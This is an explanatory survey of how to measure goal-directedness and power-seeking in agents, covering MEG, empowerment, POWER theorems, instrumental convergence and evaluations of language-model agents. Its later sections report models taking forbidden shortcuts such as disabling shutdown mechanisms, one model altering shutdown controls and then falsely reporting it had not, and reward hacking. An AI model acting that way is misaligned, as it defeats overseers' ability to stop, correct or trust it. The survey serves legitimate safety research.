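The circler takes a short proof. Let w(s) be e^(β × the value of being on square s next). From any square, π_β moves to a square within reach with probability equal to its w divided by the total w of the three squares within reach. The circler always moves from s to s + 1 and is equally likely to be on any square, so its score per step is the average over all s of

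log₂ w(s+1) − log₂ [ (w(s−1) + w(s) + w(s+1)) / 3 ]

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the second term is at least (log₂ w(s−1) + log₂ w(s) + log₂ w(s+1))/3. Averaged round the ring, both this lower bound and the first term equal the average of log₂ w, so the score can't be above 0. A goal that values all squares equally scores exactly 0. For instance, the goal of being on square 0 correctly predicts that the circler goes right on squares 5, 6 and 7, but wrongly predicts that it goes left on squares 1, 2 and 3.

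Once the two-square cycler has settled, half the runs are on square 0 and go right, and half are on square 1 and go left. The policy π_β goes right from 0 with probability at most w(1)/(w(0) + w(1)), and left from 1 with probability at most w(0)/(w(0) + w(1)). These two limits add up to 1, so the product of the probabilities is at most ¼ and the average of their base-2 logarithms is at most −1. The cycler's score is therefore at most log₂ 3 − 1 ≈ 0.58 bits a step. A goal that gives equal value to squares 0 and 1, and far less to the rest, can bring the score arbitrarily close to this limit.

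The settled goal-seeker always stays on square 0. A strong enough preference for that square predicts this almost perfectly, so the score approaches log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits a step, the maximum for three actions. The table gives the long-run scores in bits per step, including those for when the utility can also depend on the agent's moves.

| Case | Goals over squares | Goals over squares and moves |
|---|---|---|
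| Random walker | 0 | 0 |
| Circler | 0 | 1.58 |
| Two-square cycler | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Goal-seeker | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Tilted ring, random actions | 0 | 0 |
| Tilted ring, always choosing "right" | 0 | 1.58 |

Two agents with the same distribution over squares at every step satisfy any goal over squares equally well, so they get the same score in the middle column. The circler gets 0 because it is spread over the ring exactly as the random walker is. In general, the long-run score is 1.58 bits minus the action entropy of the most random policy with the same occupancy distribution. For the two-square cycler, that policy stays or switches squares with equal probability at each step, which gives 1 bit of action entropy. On the tilted ring, even a uniformly random agent ends up on square 0, so the score is 0 although the occupancy is as narrow as possible. MEG therefore corrects state entropy for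 how easily random actions would have produced the same result.

It also detects the corridor agent that always goes right, which the fixed-response test missed. That agent scores 1.58 bits for each step towards the right-hand end. At the end it scores 0.58 bits per step, because going right and staying put have the same effect there.

The last column shows how much the score depends on the choice of variables. The goal "go right" explains the circler perfectly, but an agent following any other fixed rule would also get the maximum score, even if the rule were to keep pressing a useless button. The goal "patrol the ring" is more informative, and it explains the circler almost perfectly if the state records how long ago the agent last visited each square. The score also depends on where runs start. If every run began on square 5 and the state included a clock, the goal of being on square 6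 at step 1, square 7 at step 2 and so on would raise the circler's score to the maximum.

### Experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them. Wind blows it one extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

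In one experiment, the best policy was made to act at random some of the time. With 10% random actions, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best goal the neural network found. With 50% random actions the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and with 90% both were below 0.1. The gap at 10% is probably due to the cliff. The score for a known goal depends only on average reward, and a few random steps next to the cliff lower that average a lot, even if the agent is clearly heading towards a particular place.

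In the other experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured the best policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies succeed at it. The score for the true reward fell by about half, though not steadily. The score for the best goal found stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A goal of reaching only those squares therefore explained its behaviour better than the reward it was maximising. Bostock's transformers similarly steered towards fewer outcomes than their task required. The best-fitting goal is therefore not necessarily the one the developers trained.

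The first row shows that the search can fail to find the best goal. The true reward is itself a utility function over states, so the best goal should score at least 37.8, but the average result was 34.3.

### Limits

To compute MEG, the evaluator has to be able to run other policies in the environment, not just have a log of behaviour, because π_β depends on what each action would have led to. Large environments may also require too much computation. CliffWorld has only 40 squares, and MacDermott and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary.

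A low MEG score can mean that the evaluator left out the variable that the agent's goal depends on. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for a goal that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score does not prove that the agent has no goal.

The score reflects only the situations the agent encounters. Suppose two agents start at a junction, with a maze to the left that both can solve and a hall to the right where both wander at random. If one always turns left and the other always turns right, their policies differ only at the junction, but their scores could differ by as much as the length of the run allows.

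Predicting an agent in a new environment is harder still. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and correctly knows the effects of both. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. The AI's model of how blood pressure affects the disease could take at least two forms that fit all the existing data but favour different treatments. Even an observer who knows exactly what the AI is trying to maximise can infer only that the AI puts the second treatment's advantage between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's formula is more likely to rule out a decision if the new condition was common in the old data.

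### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but a simple mechanical rule may predict behaviour better than either. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the goal with such rules. In the paper, a "device" is a system best described by how it responds to its inputs, and an "agent" is one best described by what it optimises. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. A neural network that plays Go is an agent, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

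The method uses Bayes' rule. It averages the probability of the observed actions over many possible devices, does the same for many possible agents, and gives the two explanations equal odds at the start:

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / ( P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device) )

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small maze with four coloured balloons. Each agent wants one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. Each device picks a move from its last move and what is in front of it. They found that:

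- a path that ran in circles for 25 steps was a device, with odds of hundreds of millions to one
- a path straight to a balloon was an agent, with odds of about 940 to one
- a path that took 66 steps to a balloon only 36 steps away was still an agent, with odds of about 98,000 to one
- a path that turned whenever it met a wall was a device
- a random path of 100 steps was a device with a probability of 92%.

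The last result shows a weakness of having only two categories, since neither describes random behaviour well. Another path headed for one balloon and then changed to a different one. It was classified as an agent's path only after the definition of an agent allowed occasional changes of goal.

Suppose each device on the ring has a rule for every square, and each agent has one of the eight squares as its goal. After 13 steps from square 5, the same formulas give a 94% probability that the goal-seeker is an agent and a 96% probability that the circler is a device. The probability that the two-square cycler is a device is above 99%, although its MEG is 0.58 bits a step. Its preference for squares 0 and 1 predicts its moves better than chance, but the rule "right on 0, left on 1" predicts them even better.

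These probabilities depend on which devices and agents the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues considered counting every possible computer program as a device, with shorter programs more likely. But one of those programs is an interpreter that can run any agent. Every agent is then also a device, with a description longer by the fixed length of the interpreter, so no amount of evidence could favour the agent explanation by more than a fixed amount set by that length. They suggest penalising slow programs to reduce the problem.

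### Are goals only in the observer's description?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their most serious objection is to MEG's basis in Dennett's approach, which justifies ascribing a goal by how useful it is for predicting behaviour. Several different goals can be equally useful, so someone who accepts this approach can't treat the score as a discovery about what is inside the system. More data wouldn't settle which goal the system has, since a mouse that eats cheese in every trial may only want to keep it from other mice.

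Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. To decide whether something is an agent, an observer must choose where its boundary lies, which variables could cause its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and argue that each is partly arbitrary. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A utility function that is zero everywhere fits every possible behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

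Rajcic and Søgaard add that the usual models leave out other agents. If two mice want the same piece of cheese and one sees the other walk away from it, the first mouse has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell in order to choose well. Each mouse's best action depends on the other's reasoning, and the computation quickly becomes too large. They also doubt that looking inside the system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and another network given their weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because networks that do the same thing can have very different weights, and a network's activity while it runs might reveal its task even if its weights don't.

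MEG can still be useful even though it depends on a frame, because people who agree on the variables will get the same score, as with state entropy. The circler scores 0 for goals over squares and 1.58 bits for goals over moves, and both results are correct. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. But reproducible scores can't justify saying that a system "has a goal" without naming the variables. They also don't stop an evaluator from trying many sets of variables and reporting the one with the highest score.

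### Language-model agents

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little, for the same reason that goals defined over moves reveal little about the circler. Researchers studying language models in 2025 and 2026 seem to have used related measures instead of MEG itself.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG and similar scores mix goal-directedness with ability. As shown above, a less able agent that earns less utility does get a lower score for a known goal, however hard it tries. Their own measure is

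(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

In one task, a model measures blocks with a noisy ruler and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. To estimate its full ability, researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulate the towers it would build with estimates that good. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 16.2 cm and the model's actual towers 15.9 cm, the model scores 0.75 because it achieved 0.9 cm of the possible 1.2 cm gain over random.

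Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested scored below 1, mainly because the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but didn't. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only a little. But the method assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks, so a model that was equally careless on the small and larger tasks would score 1. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies.

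An agent may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to walk to a goal. They trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurred, but usually put the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one.

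That suggests many errors came from an inaccurate map of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the figure needs a baseline, because on an open grid two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square, so even an unrelated map would make many mistakes look correct. Altering the activity at single layers also didn't change the model's moves, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the information the small network extracts.

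The same model moved towards objects that only looked like goals. When the maze contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A search for the best-fitting goal might find "collect keys" alongside the assigned task.

A utility function that fits one kind of behaviour may not explain another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94% of further choices. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for an outcome the model favoured 51% of the time,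 which is no better than chance.

The models could vary their effort. Work done after a direct appeal to do well beat work from the ordinary prompt in 77% of comparisons, and work that would fund something harmful beat work with no sponsor in only 40%. So the fitted utilities didn't predict how well the models worked. By MEG's standard, they would be a strong explanation of how the models answered questions about preferences, but no explanation of the quality of their work.

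In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is consistent. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into bias, the error of the model's typical answer, and variance, the scatter around that answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest.

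Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure supports this only in part. Scattered errors are evidence against a fixed wrong answer, but an agent could reach the same bad outcome by a different route each time. A score based on the routes would count that as scatter. Consistent errors don't establish a goal, since a model may have learned a wrong fact. The circler, for example, is perfectly consistent, but no goal over squares predicts its moves better than chance.

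## What these measures say about power-seeking

An agent can seek power and still narrow its states. In the everyday sense, an agent has power if it can choose among many possible futures. It can first widen its options and then use them to bring about one particular outcome, so that it ends up in few of those futures.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at one of four entrances to a warehouse, each equally likely. It can stay there or go to a central hub. From the hub it must enter one of eight bays, where the door locks permanently behind it. The robot always goes to the hub and then to bay 5. Over many runs, the entropy of its position is 2 bits at the start, 0 at the hub and 0 in the bay. Its empowerment over one move, the most information its next action could carry about its next position, is 1 bit at the entrance, 3 bits at the hub and 0 in the bay. The robot therefore has the most options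 at the hub, even though its position at that step is the same in every run. Measuring only at the end of the run would miss this, so it is better to track both quantities at every step.

Having power, gaining it and seeking it are also different. Someone who inherits a fortune gains power without seeking it, while a candidate who loses an election has sought power and failed to get it. Power-seeking here means choosing actions that increase one's ability to achieve a wide range of goals by more than the task requires. The robot gains options by going to the hub, but it has no other way to reach bay 5, so its route isn't evidence of power-seeking.

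### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals it might have. They write the quantity in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

The reward function R gives each state a reward, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. V\*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could earn from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

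In the simplest case, the agent can move to any of k end states and stay there, and each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. POWER is then the average of the highest of k draws, which is k/(k + 1). This is because the k draws divide the interval from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps of equal average length, and k of those gaps lie below the highest draw. POWER is 0.5 with one end state and 0.75 with three.

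The table applies the same reward distribution to the warehouse robot.

| Measure | Entrance | Hub | Bay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State entropy over many runs (bits) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment over one move (bits) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| POWER, γ close to 0 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| POWER, γ close to 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

With γ close to 0, only the next state matters, and POWER, like empowerment, rises at the hub. With γ close to 1, POWER falls at every step, because a robot at the entrance could go to the hub and then earn whatever it could earn in the long run by starting there. In an environment without chance, no action can raise POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1, so an agent can at most preserve it. An evaluator who wants to detect gains in power therefore needs a shorter horizon.

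POWER is the same everywhere on the ring of eight squares, 0.75 when γ is close to 0 and 0.89 when γ is close to 1. The goal-seeker narrows its states by 3 bits without losing any POWER, because it could leave square 0 at any time. On the tilted ring, POWER is 0.5 on every square, since no action makes a difference.

POWER depends on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that even a state in which the agent is dead has the maximum POWER if every goal in the distribution is to be dead. But POWER handles some cases better than empowerment does. In one of their examples, empowerment over n steps depends on whether n is even, so it never settles on a long-run value, whereas POWER does.

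### What the theorems prove

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues proved a version of it by counting reward functions.

A simplified game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and death is the best outcome in only two of them. Staying alive is optimal in the other four, and the same holds for any three different numbers. In general, if one action leads to a set of end states and another leads to a similar but larger set, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set. This version of the result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time.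 Shutdown is usually a single end state, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being shut down.

The theorems apply to optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The word "most" in the theorems also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, while developers choose rewards with some care.

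The count depends on how someone describes the outcomes, just as state entropy does. If the description merged the cherry and the apple into "fruit", death would be best in half the cases. If it also distinguished three ways of dying, death would be best in three quarters of them.

A state that agents avoid under most goals doesn't necessarily lack power, either. On the ring, every square has the same POWER, but a far-sighted agent with random rewards has a 7 in 8 chance of settling somewhere other than square 0. An optimal agent may also pass up power. In one counterexample, the first of two actions leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and the second to one with 0.67, but the second action is optimal with probability ⅔ because the first state's extra options are a detour for most goals.

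Real agents also can't use every option they have. Turner and colleagues note that it would be odd to say a reader has the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks the winning ticket. They therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best policies the agent knows about. In their example, two of the five end states are almost impossible to find. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 0.5. This rises to 0.75 once it learns to reach the three easy end states and to 0.83 once it learns to reach all five. An agent can thus gain power just by learning, without changing its surroundings.

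Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace the assumption that the agent is optimal with a condition called *retargetability*. Consider a decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as the rewards that developers use in training. Suppose that whenever its settings make it favour outcomes in set A, each of n ways of rearranging them makes it favour set B instead, and that no two of these rearrangements ever produce the same settings. Then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

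The theorem covers agents that maximise reward, agents that learn by trial and error which of several actions gives the most reward, and agents that pick an end state at random. It doesn't cover an agent that always makes the same choice whatever its settings. The random agent survives the simplified Pac-Man game two times in three, because two of the three endings involve surviving. In the theorem's terms, it "tends to seek power", but it isn't seeking anything. Both sets of theorems describe where agents end up and don't establish that they have a motive.

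Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult Atari game with many rooms. An early method called DQN never gets past the first room, so changing the reward cannot make it leave. A method that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword, might still stay in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values would then make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that it is speculation to conclude from this that advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

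### POWER with two agents

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) calculated POWER for simulated agents in small mazes. In a maze of 31 squares, a short-sighted agent had the most POWER at the nearest junctions, while a far-sighted agent's POWER was concentrated in the few squares at the centre of the maze. They later released their software as a toolkit called POWERplay.

Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the maze, one representing a human and the other an AI. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of many random reward functions. Its policies then stayed fixed while the AI agent learned the best response to each one. The two agents' rewards were independent, so neither had any reason to help or harm the other for its own sake. They measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all their joint positions. A negative correlation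 means positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, since both lost POWER when they stood next to each other. It made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents. The AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this option appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9.

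Part of the conflict comes from the set-up. When agents can share a square, the AI agent can't get in the human agent's way. Its position affects the human agent only because the reward functions give each combination of their positions its own random value, so the human agent in effect has preferences about where the AI agent stands. The human agent also can't adapt once the AI agent arrives. The corridor result is more informative because the conflict there has a physical cause. But even there, the calculation shows only that being able to trap the human agent is valuable on average over random goals, not how often an agent with a particular goal would trap it.

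### The login case

Song and colleagues looked for a gain in power in records of language model agents using a website. They removed the automatic login they normally used for the administration pages of an online shop, so an agent had to find and enter a username and password before it could start its task. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step managed this in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o without that memory and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed.

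The estimator EELMA scores each action by how much information it carries about what comes later. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. The negative figure reflects estimation error. Most of the evidence comes from passwords, where valid entries scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112. The difference for usernames was 0.204 bits but not statistically significant, perhaps because a correct username is useless without the right password.

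EELMA thus identified an important event without a definition of a login. However, every task in this test required the agent to log in, and the agent's instructions gave the address of the page with the passwords. An agent seeking control of the shop and one only trying to finish its task would have typed the same password and received the same score. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is power-seeking.

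An action can score high without giving the agent more options, because the score measures how far the future after the action differs from the future expected before the agent chose it. Suppose an agent at the edge of a pit with no way out has a 10% chance of jumping in. Jumping raises the probability of a future in the pit from 10% to 100%, so it scores log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, even though it removes all the agent's options. To detect a gain in power, an evaluator should compare the empowerment of the states before and after the action.

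### Controls for an evaluation

The most important control is a task that doesn't require the extra access. In the shop, an agent could answer questions about products from the public pages while the passwords are still available. If it logs in anyway, the task doesn't explain why, but habit might, since the model may have seen many examples in which logging in comes first. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, picked up keys in mazes that had no doors. An evaluator could test for habit by adding a login page that gives no extra access.

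The goals should vary too. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome without special access and two more with it, and each is equally likely to be its goal. An agent that takes the access only when its goal requires it will do so in two thirds of the runs. If the agent takes the access in 95% of the runs, it must do so in at least 85% of those where it doesn't need it. Taking unneeded access is better evidence of power-seeking than the overall rate. MEG could then measure how well "gain access" explains the agent's choices compared with its assigned goals.

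The access should also come with a disadvantage, such as extra steps or a lower reward. If an agent already knows that its goal is within reach, it should give up nothing for two further options. But if it will learn its goal only later, choosing from three outcomes instead of one raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.75, so it is sensible to give up as much as 0.25 for the extra options. An assistant that expects further instructions may therefore have a legitimate reason to keep its options open, and the evaluator has to specify what the agent knows about its future tasks.

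### Direct tests

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) built several of these controls into a test for language-model agents. Each of seven office tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that breaks the rules. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of money, and the agent could take credits from another team without the required approval. Others involve switching off the mechanisms that would shut down a machine. The researchers ran each of ten models three times on all eight versions of every task, for 1,680 runs in total. A program then checked the computer's state to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut.

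This happened in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. With 168 runs per model, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The table shows how changing the conditions affected the rate.

| Condition | Compared with | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
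| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Rules vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | Permitted and useful | −7.6 |

Telling the models that the stakes were critical had no comparable effect. The last row is the best evidence about motive, because only the usefulness of the shortcuts changes while permission stays the same. The models seem to have taken shortcuts largely because they were useful.

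The largest effect is weaker evidence of power-seeking, because it comes from the version where the official procedure is blocked and the agent can't finish the task without the shortcut. That version tests whether a model will break rules to complete its task, not whether it will take more control than the task requires. The baseline is more relevant to power-seeking, since the official procedure works there and the shortcut is forbidden. The published differences and the total of 86 imply that the baseline rate was between about 1.4% and 3.1%.

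Small changes to the instructions also made a large difference. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on three tasks with a blocked procedure, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded them to report obstacles, stated the relevant rule in the prompt, or provided an accepted way to report being stuck. A strong drive for control should have been harder to remove, though 18 runs is a small sample. *Instrumental Choices* reports no direct evidence that the models planned strategically against their users.

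Earlier tests show why such controls matter. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a study in which models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, and later analysis that attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions.

A direct test is a kind of occupancy measure that checks whether the agent ever enters any of a small set of forbidden states the evaluator chose in advance. The result is easy to interpret, but the test can't find a route to power that the evaluator didn't list. Measuring empowerment doesn't require such a list, but the evaluator then has to work out what a high score means.

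### Occupancy and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible and put a bucket over its head.

An evaluator who has a trusted policy for comparison can use the occupancy distribution to detect this sort of trick. Suppose a gardening robot's view is blocked 1% of the time under the trusted policy and 95% of the time after further training. The entropy of "blocked or clear" rises from 0.08 bits to 0.29 bits, so a measure of narrowing would miss the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 6.0 bits, which is large enough to reveal it.

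Comparing actions instead of states can miss the problem. A policy might copy the trusted one, except that at each step it has a 1% chance of putting the bucket on, and it never takes the bucket off. Until the bucket is on, the two policies differ in only 1% of their choices, but over a run of 1,000 steps, the robot spends about 90% of its time under the bucket.

A large divergence doesn't prove reward hacking, since a robot that discovers a sprinkler will also spend its time differently. Reward hacking can also produce a small divergence if the description of the state leaves out what matters. Thorstad mentions a system that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and received a reward for the height of the red block's top. It learned to stand the red block on end instead. If the evaluator recorded only that height, this could look the same as stacking.

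Reward hacking is also different from power-seeking. The robot under the bucket gets more reward even though it can see and do less than before.

### What instrumental convergence predicts

Thorstad argues that the usual case for expecting power-seeking AI conflates three claims. The first, which is easy to accept, is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The third is that they would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the law. Similarly, most people don't want to rule the world. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing everything it values.

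A common reply is that training may fail to give an AI such scruples. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in small ways but sees no good evidence of failures on the scale this reply requires. Thorstad also notes that language models understand moral limits well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

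However, a model's statements about its conduct are weak evidence of what it does. In one of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the controls that would have shut down a training job, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences didn't predict how well they worked. These findings weaken Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's answers, but they don't establish the third claim, because breaking an office rule to finish a task is far from trying to take control of a country.

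*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. Tarsney objects that the existing theorems assume particular kinds of goals and environments, and instead considers any finite series of choices by an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because its options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

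A small example shows how a ranking can fail. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two offers. The first guarantees one particular outcome. The second lets the agent name any of the three, but delivers the named outcome only half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If the agent values its best outcome at 1, the next at 0.1 and the worst at 0, the second offer is better for four of the six possible orders of preference. If the middle value is 0.9 instead, the first offer is better for four of the six. Whether most agents prefer wider or more reliable control therefore depends on what their goals are like, which the observer doesn't know.

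The problem disappears if a third offer guarantees whichever outcome the agent likes best, because no goal makes that offer worse than the others. Tarsney therefore argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Evaluators can safely test agents only where no such chance exists, so a low rate of power-seeking in a small sandbox is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with far greater opportunities.

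Tarsney also describes a weaker argument for concern, which doesn't require most AI systems to want to take over. If power is useful for most goals and training is hard to check, developers shouldn't be extremely confident before release that a new agent won't seek power. Thorstad's objection that the agent may care about other things still applies, but under this argument developers need evidence that the agent does care about them. Tarsney is unsure whether reliable training will be hard.

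None of these arguments shows which strategies training produces. Developers don't draw goals at random, and an agent learns from the environments it trains in. The variety of those environments could affect which strategies it learns. If 1,000 successful runs are all in one environment, a trick that works only there can be rewarded 1,000 times. If the runs are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be rewarded only 10 times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be rewarded 1,000 times.

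Gaining access and keeping options open might be strategies of this kind, if they increased reward in most of the training environments. To test this, an evaluator could train two groups of agents for the same number of runs, one group in a few environments and the other in many. The evaluator would then give both groups new tasks that don't require extra access and compare how often each group takes extra access when doing so lowers their reward.
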